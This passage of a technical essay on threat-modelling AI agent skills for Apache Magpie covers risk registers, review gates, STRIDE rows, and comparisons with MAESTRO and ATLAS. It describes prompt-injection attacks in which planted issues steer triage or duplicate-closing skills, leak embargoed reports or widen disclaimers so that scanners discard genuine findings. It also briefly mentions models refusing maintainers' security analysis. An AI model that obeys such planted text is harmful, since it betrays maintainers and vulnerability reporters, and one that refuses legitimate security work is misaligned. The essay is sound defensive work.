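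**A disclaimed report.** Suppose someone reports that `agent-guard` allowed a command that reads an SSH key, a file used to log in to other machines. The project supports the guard, and nothing closes the report before step 7. The outcome at that step is "by design", because D4 states that the guard isn't a sandbox and doesn't cover such a command.

But if the reporter was using Magpie's secure setup, the sandbox should have blocked the read, and Magpie claims that the agent can't read credential files there. A triager who stops at D4 would never get to that claim. The developers found similar overreach in D2, D5 and D6, partly by replaying past reports, and added exceptions. D4 has an exception for failures of the guard's own checks, and would benefit from one for this case. Until D4 has one, a triager should check whether a report about the wrong component also describes a fault in another.

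Entry 3 has the opposite mismatch. A report that a public patch reveals an embargoed bug matches no disclaimer. It also matches no claim if the claims are read strictly, because Magpie's promise to withhold tracker contents, unpublished CVE numbers and security wording does not cover the code. The report seems to end at step 9, so the maintainers would have to decide again on a risk they accepted in May. Each accepted gap should have a matching disclaimer or condition.

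### Does a public list help attackers and excuse delay?

Writing a gap down is easier than fixing it, and can make the risk look managed. Magpie's record gives this complaint some support. The November register contains the same eleven gaps as the May one, with essentially the same triggers, partly because the developers deliberately kept the old model unchanged when they reorganised the document. But in May, entry 4 cited an automated settings check as catching bad changes, while the list of controls marked that check as planned. Until the check shipped, the project was accepting a risk partly because of a control it didn't have.

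The usual reply to this complaint is to add reopening triggers, but they help only with entries whose triggers can fire. The complaint seems right about entries 1 and 5. They describe work the project intends to do, so each should be an issue with an owner and a deadline, and the register can link to that issue until the work is finished.

The complaint that publishing a threat model helps attackers is weaker. Kohnfelder and Shostack answer it with the principle of open design, which says that security shouldn't depend on hiding how a system works. They argue that if a published threat model would help an attacker, it has probably exposed a real vulnerability that needs fixing. They concede that revealing a missing or inadequate mitigation is dangerous. They support their argument with examples and experience, but don't measure what happens after publication.

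Their argument fits Magpie well because its skills and tools are already public, so an attacker can see from the code that nothing limits incoming mail. An adopter's own register, though, could give an attacker new information. He would learn little from "We have no rotation policy", but "our release token is two years old and has write access" could save him some searching. It makes sense to publish the general gap and keep the particular instance private until somebody has fixed it.

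Publishing also saves maintainers time. CNCF's *The AI driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026) warns that a report can take hours or days to evaluate even if the threat model rules it out. In *Not a security issue* (2026), a developer describes running AI-assisted scanners on curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. The project publishes a list of sixteen categories of bug that it doesn't treat as security issues, with reasons for each. The scanners read the list and demoted matching findings themselves. One found a crash caused by a deeply nested form, but filed it as an ordinary bug because the user would have to run curl with an attacker's settings.

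The developer saw less noise than in comparable runs on projects without a written policy, though he gives no counts. He credits the policy's stated reasons, which let a reader apply an exclusion to cases the maintainers hadn't foreseen. That is a good argument for stating reasons in a risk register too. Not everyone will read a published policy, however. The maintainer who writes Adventures in Nodeland complains of researchers and bots who insist on claims that a quick read of the threat model would rule out.

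An overbroad disclaimer is more dangerous when scanners follow the list, because a tool could discard a genuine finding before anyone routes it. Apache Doris' *Security Policy* sensibly asks scanners to report findings that its threat model excludes and label them as excluded, so a person can still disagree with the exclusion.

### Two entries for the invented family

The operator drafts two entries, one for the risk left over from FD-1 and XS-1 and one for a login she hasn't changed yet.

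| Field | RR-1: sound | RR-2: rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | A misleading issue may still persuade find-duplicates to propose closing a newer, genuine report, and the operator may approve it | Draft-fix runs with a login that can read the private tracker |
| Reason | Checking every duplicate by hand would cost most of the time the skill saves, and maintainers can reopen a closed issue | An attack is unlikely, and the operator reviews every pull request |
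| Accepted by | The operator and a second maintainer, 1 December 2026 | The team |
| Reopens when | A monthly check of ten random closures finds a wrong one; somebody changes what the skill reads; or 1 June 2027 arrives | An attacker exploits it |

Under RR-1, the second maintainer reads ten closed issues a month against their supposed duplicates. This is a small job, and it doesn't depend on the person whose bug disappeared coming back to complain. One month without errors proves little, but after six, the formula used earlier for test runs puts the error rate at no more than about 5 per cent, if the closures are independent and the skill hasn't changed.

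The operator should reject RR-2 because she can give draft-fix a narrower token instead. The reason given in RR-2 includes no evidence that an attack is unlikely, and the review happens after the agent could have read an embargoed report. RR-2 names only "the team", so there is no specific person to ask. The people who reported vulnerabilities in confidence are the most exposed, but they had no say. A successful attacker would have good reason to keep quiet, so the trigger might never fire. If the operator can't replace the token today, she should stop running draft-fix until she can.

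## How can a new skill be held back until the threat model covers it?

A project can adopt a threat-model gate, a rule that no new or changed skill may ship until the threat model covers it. The gate works only if the rule applies to the skills that bring new threats and someone or something stops skills that break it. Magpie's developers have had a gate since May 2026, but its record is weak on both points.

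### The rules so far

Apache Magpie ties four kinds of change to the threat model:

| Change | What has to come with it |
|---|---|
| A new Drafting skill | A STRIDE row in the matching family's table; without one, the skill doesn't pass review |
| A change to the shared sandbox settings | Updates to the trust boundaries and the list of controls |
| A change to the 16-step security process | Updates to the affected STRIDE rows and residual risks |
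| A release with a new major version number or a new Drafting skill | An audit of the assumptions, adversaries and residual risks, with a security review by the parent foundation |

These rules date from the May version. In October, the developers added a list of events that call for a revision, such as a new skill family, a new way of installing Magpie, a change in what runs outside the sandbox, or a report that exposes a gap in the model. These events prompt an update after a change has shipped, so they don't hold anything back. The list also omits a new skill in an existing family. That skill needs a row only if it is a Drafting skill, and 72 of Magpie's 85 skills aren't.

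The release audit can hold back a new skill, but it doesn't protect people who install from the plugin marketplace. A new skill can reach them as soon as somebody merges it.

### What happened to the new security skills

The May model from Apache Steward covers eight security skills. Apache Magpie's *Security workflow skill family* now lists sixteen. These are the eight that the May model doesn't mention, with the modes that Apache Magpie gives them:

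| Skill | Mode | Coverage in November |
|---|---|---|
| `security-model-prepare` | Drafting | Family F, with seven new rows |
| `security-model-update` | Drafting | Family F, same rows |
| `security-model-verify` | Triage | Family F, same rows |
| `security-issue-import-from-scan` | Triage | Family A, no new rows |
| `security-issue-import-via-forwarder` | Triage | Family A, no new rows |
| `security-issue-triage` | Triage | Family B, no new rows |
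| `security-submit-to-oss-scan` | Drafting | None |
| `security-tracker-stats-dashboard` | Read-only support | None |

The rule worked for Family F. Its skills came with seven new rows and seven new controls, which also covered a Triage skill, though the rule didn't require that.

Family A grew from three skills to five and family B from three to four, but A still has its original seven rows and B its original six. This didn't break the rule, because all three additions are Triage skills, but they do bring new threats. The forwarder skill handles reports that reach the project through a broker, and its tool uses the message to work out who deserves credit. An outsider could imitate the broker's format and name the wrong person. Row A.5 covers a reporter who poses as a committer, which is a different claim and needs different evidence. A human is supposed to confirm credit before it becomes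 public, so the consequences may be small, but a new row would record that this safeguard matters.

The threat model's families include fourteen of the sixteen skills, omitting the dashboard and the skill that enrols a project with Anthropic's scanner for open-source software. The threat model gives a total of fifteen, probably because it leaves out the dashboard as a supporting tool. The skill missing from the families would then be the enrolment skill, but no page confirms this. The counts have disagreed for a long time. An early README in the Apache Software Foundation's code repository lists nine lifecycle skills and a dashboard, while a mid-2026 README from Apache Magpie lists nine security skills in all.

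The enrolment skill is the clearest failure, because it is a Drafting skill. It broke the rule as worded in the table, which covers every new Drafting skill. It may not have broken the version in the threat model's introduction, which mentions only Drafting skills that touch a security tracker, because it seems to work from the project's published security model. It deserves a row either way, because it drafts a threat-model summary for the scanner, and a summary that disclaimed too much could lead the scanner to discard genuine findings. It also prepares a container recipe and guides the maintainer through testing it, so code may run on her machine before anyone reviews the pull request.

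Outside the security family, Magpie has nine more Drafting skills, including `issue-fix-workflow`, the counterpart of `draft-fix`. None of them has a row. Their authors had nowhere to put one, since the tables contain only security families and the old appendix still describes general Drafting skills as proposed. The properties claimed in the October draft do apply to these skills, but the threat model doesn't analyse what an attacker could do with each one.

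### A review rule without a required reviewer

The row rule works only if a reviewer applies it. In November, Magpie's main branch required a pull request and passing automated checks, but no approval from a second person. The developers describe this as temporary while they work on the marketplace, and list restoring the requirement as an open question. This doesn't mean that anyone has merged a skill unreviewed. Contributors can still review each other's work voluntarily, and those who wrote family F clearly took the rule seriously, but nothing stops the merge if one of them forgets.

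A similar rule has already failed. Each skill that uses the vetted-ops tool has to appear in that tool's policy, and reviewers check this by hand. The developers' records of past problems include a skill that was missing from the policy. This kind of omission is easy to miss because the reviewer has to notice that an entry is missing from a file the pull request doesn't change.

Magpie's automated settings check now runs on every pull request that changes the shared sandbox settings. It catches weakened settings but doesn't check whether the author has updated the threat model to match.

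Apache Magpie's *skill-and-tool-validator* page lists no check for a STRIDE row either. According to the page, the validator rejects a skill with missing metadata, broken links, a hardcoded project name, or a name that doesn't match its folder. It warns about problems such as an overlong description or shared project settings that weaken the safety baseline.

The validator provides most of what such a check would need. Apache Magpie's *Labels and capabilities* explains that each skill declares its family, from a closed list that the validator enforces, and its capability, the phase of work it performs. Skills also declare their mode. A few lines of code could therefore reject any Drafting skill whose name doesn't appear in the STRIDE tables. That would have caught the enrolment skill, but none of the three Triage skills.

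### A gate based on reads, writes and credentials

A skill's mode describes the kind of work it does, which is a poor guide to its risk. A better gate would start from the lists of reads, writes and credentials used to find the trust boundaries. Each skill's metadata would include these lists, and a separate shared file would record who can read and write to each store.

An automated check could then run on every pull request:

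```text
for each skill:
    if it has no declaration: FAIL
    if the STRIDE tables do not name it: FAIL

    for each store it reads:
        if outsiders' text can reach the store
           and no row covers store → skill: FAIL

        for each place it writes:
            if more people can read the place than the store
               and no row covers store → place: FAIL

    for each read or write its credentials allow:
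        if the declaration omits it
           and no row covers the extra access: FAIL
```

The threat model covers a skill's crossing of a trust boundary when a row names both the skill and the crossing. Skills can share a row, but someone has to add the new skill's name, and a reviewer then has to decide whether the row describes it. A note that the author considered a crossing and found no threat also counts if it gives a reason.

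The check can confirm that a row exists, but a human has to judge whether the threat is plausible and whether the mitigation would work. Magpie would therefore need to require approval again, at least for changes to skills, the threat model and the shared file of stores. Otherwise an author could pass the check by writing "prompt injection" in one cell and "sanitise input" in the next.

The audience and trustworthiness of each store belong in the shared file because an author in a hurry might simply describe the private tracker as internal. Keeping them there also means that if a project makes a private repository public, one edit makes the check re-examine every skill that reads from or writes to it.

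An existing skill can change too. If find-duplicates also starts reading release notes that outsiders can write, it will fail the check, but a change to its instructions that leaves its reads and writes the same will not. To catch such changes, each row could store a fingerprint of the skill file it was written for, and the check could require a new review whenever the current file doesn't match. A full review for every spelling correction would be tiresome, so a reviewer should be able to confirm with one click that the row still applies.

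Authors can also declare too little. A skill that leaves the private tracker off its list will pass, even though the agent can still read that tracker with the operator's login. The best remedy is to generate the skill's permissions from its declaration, much as GitHub compiles an agent workflow's header into the file that runs. A skill whose declaration omits the private tracker then can't read it. A project that can't do this should compare the declaration with the token's actual scope, as the last part of the pseudocode does.

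The check should run from the copy on the main branch, so that an author can't weaken it in the same pull request that adds the skill. Magpie already does this for the program that labels pull requests.

If the check were turned on for all of Magpie, 71 of the 85 skills would fail on the first day, because the STRIDE tables name only 14. The developers could list those 71 as exceptions, forbid additions to the list, and remove each skill once they have written its row in the tables. New skills would have to meet the full rule immediately, and the length of the list would show how much work remained.

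### Weekly-digest

Suppose the operator of the invented skill family adds a fourth skill, weekly-digest. Every Friday it reads the public and private trackers, then publishes a summary of the week's work on the project's website. It doesn't write code or open pull requests.

Under a Drafting-only rule, this skill needs no row. In Magpie's terms it would probably be a Triage or support skill, and the closest capability label would be "stats", which Magpie defines as read-only dashboards and similar reports. The skill does only read the trackers, but it publishes something derived from text that only the security team can read.

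The stronger gate produces these results:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Do the STRIDE tables name the skill? | Fail |
| Public issues → weekly-digest | Fail: anyone can write there, and no row covers it |
| Private tracker → weekly-digest | Fail: strangers' reports end up there, and no row covers it |
| Public issues → website | Pass: everyone can already read both |
| Private tracker → website | Fail: the audience grows from the security team to everyone, and no row covers it |
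| Undeclared access | Fail: the operator's login can also label and close issues |

The last failure is the easiest to fix. Using a read-only token for the trackers and a separate token for the website removes the extra access.

For the private tracker, the operator first considers publishing only numbers. A script would count the open security reports for each part of the program, so the model would never see their text. But if the parser's count goes from zero to one on Friday, and on Monday a pull request changes how the parser handles large files, the embargo watcher has a good idea of what the report concerns without injecting anything or reading any of it. A total for the whole project would reveal less, though in a quiet project even that could be a clue.

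She then asks why the digest needs the private tracker at all. She wanted it to mention fixed vulnerabilities, which the project already lists on its public advisory page. Reading that page instead removes both crossings that involve the private tracker. Prompting this change is the most useful thing the gate does here, and it happens before she has written a row.

One crossing remains, and she writes this row for it:

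| ID | Category | Adversary | Boundary | Threat | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WD-1 | Tampering | Outside reporter, through the steered agent | Input → output | A false claim in an issue appears on the website as project news | A script supplies the counts and links; the approval prompt shows the source beside each sentence |

Where a skill publishes its output also matters. If weekly-digest posted its summary as an issue on the public tracker, triage-issue and find-duplicates would read it the following week, and a false claim in the digest could influence a label or closure. The declarations contain the same arrows as the graph of skills and stores, so the check could redraw the graph for each pull request and list any new path through several skills.

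Magpie's tracker dashboard is a real skill of roughly this kind. It reads the private tracker and produces a web page showing the backlog and how long reports take to reach each stage. One of its settings files controls what it publishes. If only the security team sees the page, there may be no leak. An adopter who puts it on a public site would want to know whether small counts can reveal an embargoed report, but the threat model has no STRIDE row for the dashboard.

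### Attacks on the threat model itself

A complete set of rows won't help if an attacker can persuade the project to disclaim the threat they describe. Rows F.3 and F.4 cover attackers who plant text to get a false entry into the list of known non-findings, or to widen a claim until it is used to close genuine reports. The gate wouldn't detect either change, because every skill would still have its rows.

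Magpie counters the first attack with M.32, which requires a known non-finding to cite an existing claim that covers the affected component. A comment that "the team agreed this is by design" doesn't qualify, and neither does a failure to reproduce the bug. If no existing claim covers the component, an attacker has to widen one first, which makes F.4 the more important attack to stop.

The defence against widening is M.33, which replays every report the project has fixed. If the proposed wording fails this test, the author may resolve the conflict only by narrowing the wording.

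The developers ran a similar test on their October draft. Magpie has no published advisories, so they took about 40 issues, pull requests and code-scanner alerts from its history and routed each one blind through the draft. Three claims in the draft would have led to closing problems the project had considered worth fixing. Reviewers then found two more overbroad statements.

| Overbroad statement in the draft | What it would have closed | Found by |
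|---|---|---|
| Tools for developing Magpie are unsupported | A test runner that followed links to files outside the sandbox | Replay |
| D2: bans on shell commands are only advice | Bans on writing files that had no effect | Replay |
| D5: limits on which skill may call an operation are not a boundary | A policy file that the agent could edit | Replay |
| D6: the container gateway is not a security boundary | A failure to keep one project's containers from another's | Review |
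| Failures in dependencies are out of model | A malicious package that escapes one of Magpie's own containment measures | Review |

These were ordinary drafting mistakes, not attacks. In each, a reasonable disclaimer covered slightly more than intended. A hostile change could look much the same, so the replay is useful even if the project doesn't expect anyone to plant text in its tracker. The replay also exposed five gaps in what Magpie promised, which the five claims added in November were written to cover. After that revision, the developers routed the fixed items again and found that none would be closed.

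The two mistakes that reviewers found show the limits of the method. A replay can only expose wording that conflicts with a report in the collection. Suppose a widened disclaimer would wrongly close a share f of genuine reports, and the project replays n past reports that are typical of future ones. The chance that at least one of them exposes the mistake is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With 40 reports, that is about 87 per cent if the disclaimer would close one genuine report in twenty, and about 33 per cent if it would close one in a hundred. An attacker could do better than chance by checking which items Magpie replayed, since it publishes their numbers, and looking for a type of flaw that isn't among them.

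The test also can't detect a threat model that disclaims too little. A model that disclaimed nothing would pass, and maintainers would then have to investigate every report. The agent that proposes a change also performs the replay, so a separate script or a second person should compare the old and new outcomes before anyone accepts a wider disclaimer. The same precaution applies to marking an input as trusted or editing the shared file of stores, because either change can make a failing check pass.

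### GitLab's approach

GitLab puts more effort into the quality of a threat model than into blocking work that lacks one. An AI agent interviews the author about a feature, then drafts a diagram, a table of threats and a classification of the data involved. The author confirms each threat, and the agent scores the document against a 22-point checklist. The result goes into a draft merge request, GitLab's equivalent of a pull request.

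The feature's own team then compares the draft with how the feature works, removes false threats and adds missing ones. GitLab's application security staff review the finished document, but according to the company's handbook, their review doesn't replace the team's check. Having both is sensible because a security specialist may not know that a skill also loads the comments on an issue, and the skill's author may not know why that matters.

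GitLab asks teams to revisit a threat model when a feature changes, when people start using it in a different setting, or when a review finds gaps. The second trigger is worth copying because a skill that was safe on a public tracker can become dangerous when an adopter points it at a private one, even if nobody has edited the skill. A check on declarations would detect this only if the adopter ran it against the new settings.

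GitLab's handbook describes no check that stops a merge when a feature has no threat model, so somebody has to remember to ask for one. GitLab also stores its threat models in a separate repository from the product. For a small family of skills, it seems better to keep the threat model beside the skill files, so that one pull request can change both and one check can compare them.

### Does a gate just produce paperwork?

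Authors can fill in a skill's row in the threat model without thinking about the threats, as people do with compliance forms. An author in a hurry to ship can copy another skill's row and change the name. An agent can do this even faster, and if it writes both the skill and its row, the row will be fluent, well formatted and possibly useless. Volunteers may also decide that contributing isn't worth the trouble, which hurts an open-source project.

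Documents that no program checks also go out of date. Magpie gives the number of its security skills as fourteen, fifteen or sixteen in different places. GitLab has a similar but smaller problem. *Threat Modeling* offers an issue template for documenting a new threat model, but GitLab tells staff in its how-to guide not to open an issue for one. Requiring more documents could just create more inconsistencies like these.

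Magpie's record gives some reason to think that a gate can do better. When the row rule applied to family F, the resulting threats were specific, including one about a confidential detail hidden in a branch name, which doesn't look like form-filling. The failures were mostly omissions by people who weren't required to write anything. A program is good at finding omissions, and checking for them also keeps the list of skills accurate.

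The writing can also be kept short. A skill that crosses no boundary needs only its declaration. One that reads and writes exactly what neighbouring skills do can share their rows, although a reviewer should be suspicious if its input comes in a different form, as with the scanner files in family A. GitLab similarly often asks for only three of the seven steps in PASTA, its formal method.

To find out whether her gate is worth keeping, the operator could record whether the check or the review led anyone to remove an input, narrow a token or change a mitigation for each new skill. Weekly-digest would count, since it lost its access to the private tracker. If ten skills in a row go through unchanged, either skill authors have learned to design them well or the reviewers have stopped reading the submissions. She could submit a skill with a deliberately poor row to help her tell which.

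## Does STRIDE suit language-model agents, or do other methods find more?

A gate can ensure that every skill has rows in the threat model, but the quality of those rows depends on the method used to find the threats. Researchers have measured how well people apply STRIDE to ordinary software. Several newer methods are designed for agents, but there is very little evidence so far about which of them finds more threats.

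### What the student experiments measured

Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, in *A descriptive study of Microsoft’s threat modeling technique*, had 57 master's students analyse a digital publishing system for newspapers. Working in small teams, the students drew a diagram of the system, matched its parts to the STRIDE categories, and looked for threats with the help of Microsoft's checklists. Security experts then marked their reports on two measures:

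precision = correct threats / all threats the team reported

recall = correct threats / all threats the team should have found

In the first two years, ten teams analysed a version of the system with no security controls. The average team reported 21 correct threats and 5 incorrect ones, and missed 39. Average precision was 81 per cent and recall 36 per cent. In the third year, four teams analysed a version with login and access controls, and scored 76 per cent for precision and 31 per cent for recall.

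The students were usually right about the threats they reported, but they missed most of the threats present and didn't seem to realise how many. Denial of service was the worst category, with almost three times as many missed threats as correct ones. Repudiation produced the most errors, often because the team's description was too vague to judge. Apache Magpie's tables contain only one denial-of-service row, which is another reason to re-examine that column.

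Finding and writing up a correct threat took over one person-hour on average, and teams that spent longer didn't find more. One team found 53 threats and missed only two, but it also reported 15 incorrect ones, the most of any team.

The recall figure is hard to apply to agent skills because the experts counted missed threats by noting which applicable entries in Microsoft's checklists a team had not illustrated. Recall therefore means the share of a known list that the students recovered. A kind of threat absent from the list, as prompt injection would have been, couldn't count as missed. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether another method would have done better.

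*Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared* (Tuma and Scandariato, 2018) compared two ways of using STRIDE on a home monitoring system. About half of the 27 student teams examined each component separately (per element). The others examined each exchange between components, such as a sensor sending a reading to a gateway (per interaction). Precision was 60 per cent for both groups. Recall was 62 per cent for the per-element teams and 49 per cent for the per-interaction teams, a statistically significant difference.

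The wider view didn't find more threats here, though it might have been expected to help with cross-skill threats. The reason may be that the reference chart for interactions is longer and harder to use. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022) repeated the comparison with 45 students and found no significant difference in precision or in correct threats per hour, though this time the per-interaction teams were slightly ahead. The replication left out recall, the measure on which the original groups had differed.

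The most useful result for a skill author comes from *Finding security threats that matter*, in which Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues compared STRIDE with a variant called eSTRIDE at two automotive organisations. Both methods produced the same number of threats in the same amount of time, but the people using eSTRIDE found twice as many high-priority ones. As Tuma describes it, eSTRIDE starts by analysing what is valuable in the system, then follows whole scenarios through the diagram. The operator repaired row FD-1 in a similar way, starting with the worst result the skill could cause. The evidence for eSTRIDE is thin, though, because the study had only 15 participants in four teams.

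### Newer tests, with agents and language models

*Beyond the Mandate* (2026) compares STRIDE with MAESTRO, a method designed for agents, on a protocol that lets agents make payments. The STRIDE threat entries came from five runs of STRIDE-GPT, a tool that uses a language model to write them. Another model then judged how many threats in a MAESTRO-derived catalogue those entries covered. An entry that described the general failure but missed a detail specific to the protocol counted as a partial match, so STRIDE's result depends heavily on how much weight partial matches are given.

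The comparison also looks for STRIDE rows that have no counterpart in the catalogue. Without that step, STRIDE could at best have matched the catalogue. The comparison still measures only how far the two lists agree, so it cannot reveal a threat that both methods miss. The comparison also tests a language model's use of STRIDE, which may differ from a maintainer's.

Language models may not use STRIDE well. In *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026) tested eight models in 52 configurations on sorting 5G network threats into the six STRIDE categories. Larger models generally did better, but the gains were neither consistent nor large enough for reliable threat modelling, and some of the output was invalid.

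If a project has an agent draft its rows, missing a threat would be worse than misfiling one, because a reviewer can move a misfiled threat. A classification test doesn't measure whether the agent misses threats.

*STRIDE-AI* reports a test on a single sandboxed system built on Llama-3-8b, a small model. Indirect injections succeeded 75 per cent of the time before any mitigation, and 10 per cent of the time after the researchers wrapped incoming emails in labelled tags. This shows that one defence helped on one model, but not that the framework finds threats that plain STRIDE would miss.

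### What each rival makes visible

**MAESTRO** divides an agent system into seven layers: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment infrastructure, observability, compliance, and the wider ecosystem of agents and tools. The reviewer looks for threats within each layer and for chains of threats that cross layers.

Leath and Huang (2026), in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, used a code scanner called TITO to examine an assistant that could run shell commands, edit files, browse the web, query a database and send notifications. The scanner found nine threats. The most interesting was a chain in which a user's text reached the model, the model's output went to the tools unchecked, and the saved conversation carried the text into later sessions.

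TITO's developers argue that MAESTRO offers something "STRIDE alone cannot", partly because an agent's trust boundaries shift as it runs. But they are judging their own scanner, and they compare it mainly with tools that flag one line of code at a time. A person using STRIDE can find attack chains too, as Magpie's developers did in May with the injection that waits a week in the tracker. TITO still classifies each threat with a variant of STRIDE, so the example supports using both methods. The scanner also produced 204 recommendations for one moderately complex agent, which suggests that a thorough analysis can leave reviewers with a lot of work.

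**MITRE ATLAS** is a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, sorted by tactic, meaning what the attacker is trying to do at each stage. OpenClaw's draft threat model sorts its 37 threats under eight of these tactics, from reconnaissance to impact. It rates 6 of the threats critical and 16 high, and links many of them into chains. In one chain, a poisoned web page steers the agent, the agent explores its environment, and a web-fetching tool sends data out. Laying out an attack in order helps defenders see where to interrupt it.

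The ratings transfer less well. Four of OpenClaw's six critical threats involve a malicious skill, while injection through fetched content is only rated high. For a maintainer who writes her own skills and uses them to read strangers' issues, that order should probably be reversed. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to language-model systems, also adjusts severity to the setting. It scores an attack that wastes a model's tokens higher if the attacker doesn't need high privileges.

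**OWASP**, a non-profit organisation known for its lists of common software flaws, also publishes a top ten for agentic applications. The list is a quick reminder of known problems such as goal hijacking, but it doesn't take reviewers through their own system, and a top ten has to leave things out. Microsoft uses both STRIDE and the OWASP list in its Agent Governance Toolkit. The toolkit's threat model has a STRIDE table and points to a separate document that maps the toolkit to every category on OWASP's list. *LLM in the Middle* also combines the two, giving each STRIDE threat in its tables an OWASP category where one fits.

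**Lifecycle taxonomies** sort threats by the stage at which they enter a skill's life: writing, publication, installation, running or updating. The 2026 survey by Jiang and colleagues covers skills from discovery to later updates. This approach is good at exposing a skill that becomes malicious after an update. It is less useful for a benign skill that reads a malicious issue, because nearly all of that threat falls in the running stage.

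### MAESTRO and ATLAS applied to triage-issue

The operator could go through `triage-issue` again, once with MAESTRO's layers and once with the ATLAS tactics in OpenClaw's draft, and compare the results with her six STRIDE rows.

| Threat | MAESTRO layer that suggests it | ATLAS tactic that suggests it | Existing row |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model update makes the labels less accurate | Foundation models, observability | None | None |
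| The log saved for TI-3 keeps a password that a user posted by mistake and then deleted | Data operations | None | None |
| A stranger files harmless issues to learn which wording changes the summary | None | Reconnaissance | None |
| An issue leads the skill to write a summary that hides what the operator is approving | None | Defence evasion | None |
| A false claim survives in a summary and misleads `find-duplicates` | Ecosystem | Persistence | XS-1, but none for `triage-issue` alone |
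| An issue makes the skill publish an embargoed report | Several, as a chain | Exfiltration | TI-4 |
| Nobody can tell whether the operator or the skill chose a label | Observability | None | TI-3 |
| A clear summary draws attention to a vulnerability that a user reported in public by mistake | None | None | None, though discussed with TI-4 |

The password in the log is the most awkward of these problems, because the operator created it by fixing another. TI-3 keeps a copy of each issue, so the original text remains even when a reporter edits it for a good reason. Deleting the logs after a month and restricting who can read them would be a sensible compromise.

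MAESTRO's layers don't suggest an adversary or a result, so they wouldn't separate TI-4 from TI-6, which need different defences. The ATLAS tactics assume an attacker with a goal, so they don't suggest the model update or the disputed label. Neither method leads naturally to the embargo watcher, who only has to read what the skill publishes.

The table doesn't show that the other methods find more than STRIDE, because the operator used them after STRIDE and was looking for gaps. Another pass with STRIDE might have found some of the same threats, particularly if she had added the log to her diagram as a data store. To compare the methods fairly, she could give two colleagues the same description of the skill and two hours each, and have each use a different method.

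### The case against STRIDE, and a reply

STRIDE was designed for software whose code determines its behaviour. One objection to using it for agents is that it has no category for an agent that is misled but stays within its permissions. Suppose a stranger writes an issue that leads `triage-issue` to propose the label "ready to fix", and the operator approves it. Nobody has impersonated anyone or exceeded a permission, so an author who looks for elevation of privilege will find none and may overlook the attack.

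STRIDE also misses gradual error. If a new version of the model mislabels 10 per cent of issues instead of 2 per cent, there is no single event to describe. Some harm also has no attacker, as when an agent gets stuck in a loop overnight and uses up the month's budget. *ASTRIDE* adds a seventh category, but it covers attacks on agents, so it wouldn't help with either problem.

The reply is that STRIDE classifies effects, including those in all three cases. The wrong label and the less accurate model are both tampering because they damage the tracker's integrity. The runaway agent is denial of service, and Microsoft's table lists "runaway agents" there without mentioning an attacker. On this view, the obstacle is the adversary column that Magpie and the invented family add to their rows, because an author who has to name a persona will tend to leave out accidents.

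The reply is mostly right, but it understates how much a category's name affects what people look for. Few authors will think of a model update when they read "tampering". Microsoft's own document gives the critics some support, because someone who read only its STRIDE table would miss slow drift, which is listed under the toolkit's monitoring component, and hurried approvals, which are listed under residual risks.

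A few extra questions would deal with most of this at little cost:

- What could the skill get wrong without exceeding its permissions?
- What happens if the model gets slightly worse and nobody notices?
- What reads the output next, and when?
- What does the operator see when she approves it, and who wrote that text?

The second question leads to a new row, with an honest entry in the adversary column:

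| ID | Category | Adversary | Boundary | Threat | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TI-7 | Tampering | None | Output | After a model update, the skill proposes "invalid" for more genuine bugs, and the operator approves them in bulk | After each update, a script replays 50 old issues with known labels and stops the skill if four or more come out wrong |

If the true error rate had risen from 2 to 10 per cent, this check would detect the increase about three times in four. If the rate were still 2 per cent, it would stop the skill needlessly about one time in 50. Testing on more issues would reduce both missed increases and needless stops.

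Some harms don't fit STRIDE even with the extra questions. `triage-issue` might write duller summaries of issues from people whose English is weak, so that developers take longer to pick up their bugs. The labels would be correct and nothing would leak. A project should care about this, but it is a problem of quality and fairness that neither MAESTRO's layers nor the ATLAS tactics cover. Maintainers can find it by comparing the summaries the skill writes when different people report the same bug.

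### Why did Magpie change its format?

In October 2026, Magpie's developers reorganised their threat model around the Alpha-Omega rubric, a template with 19 sections covering the project's scope, its inputs and outputs, its dependencies and adversaries, what it promises and disclaims, and how to handle a report. STRIDE prompts an author to ask what could go wrong at a given point, while the rubric has the author state what the project promises and what would count as breaking the promise. In Magpie's version, none of the sections replaces going through STRIDE's six categories at each boundary.

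The rubric also needed adapting to agents. Its terms for the symptoms of a flaw include memory-safety errors, which don't apply to a collection of prompts and command-line tools. The developers kept "crash", "information leak" and "wrong output", and added terms for unapproved actions, bypassed or weakened checks, and code that ran where it shouldn't.

A list of promises handles accidents better than a table of adversaries. One of Magpie's promises is that contributors don't inherit one maintainer's personal settings. Contributors had inherited such settings before, and a report of it happening again would be valid whether or not anyone meant harm. But the format doesn't settle every such case. The developers also considered a past complaint that models had refused to help with security analysis. A maintainer with a real vulnerability to fix could reasonably see a refusal as a loss of availability.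 The new threat model counts it as a dependency's failure, which falls outside what Magpie promises.

Apache Magpie's developers give no reason for the restructuring in the change log, so any explanation is an inference. They most likely wanted a document that people and scanners could use to sort vulnerability reports, since they introduce the new model as a guide to what the project promises and "how to route a finding against it". The three security-model skills added in September already refer to the rubric's numbered sections, so by October the developers may have been applying their own method to Magpie. They also wanted to cover the whole project, but they could have done that with more STRIDE tables, so that aim alone doesn't explain the change.

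Their decision suggests that they found the STRIDE tables insufficient as a complete threat model, but not that they found them useless. The rule that a new Drafting skill needs a STRIDE row still applies, and two of the new claims cite the old model. But the appendix stays only until the project's governing committee approves its removal, and nobody has written STRIDE rows for the boundaries and adversaries added in October.

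The restructuring also doesn't show that the rubric finds more threats. The developers recorded replaying past problems against the new draft, but not against the STRIDE tables. Some of those problems, such as the leaks of security wording described in D.1, would have matched a STRIDE row. Others, such as the policy file that the agent could edit, would not have matched, but the tables never covered the enforcement layer. The October draft had an advantage because its developers could already have known about most of the problems when they wrote it. A better test would use problems discovered after November and include STRIDE rows for the enforcement layer, written by someone who hadn't seen that layer's bug reports.
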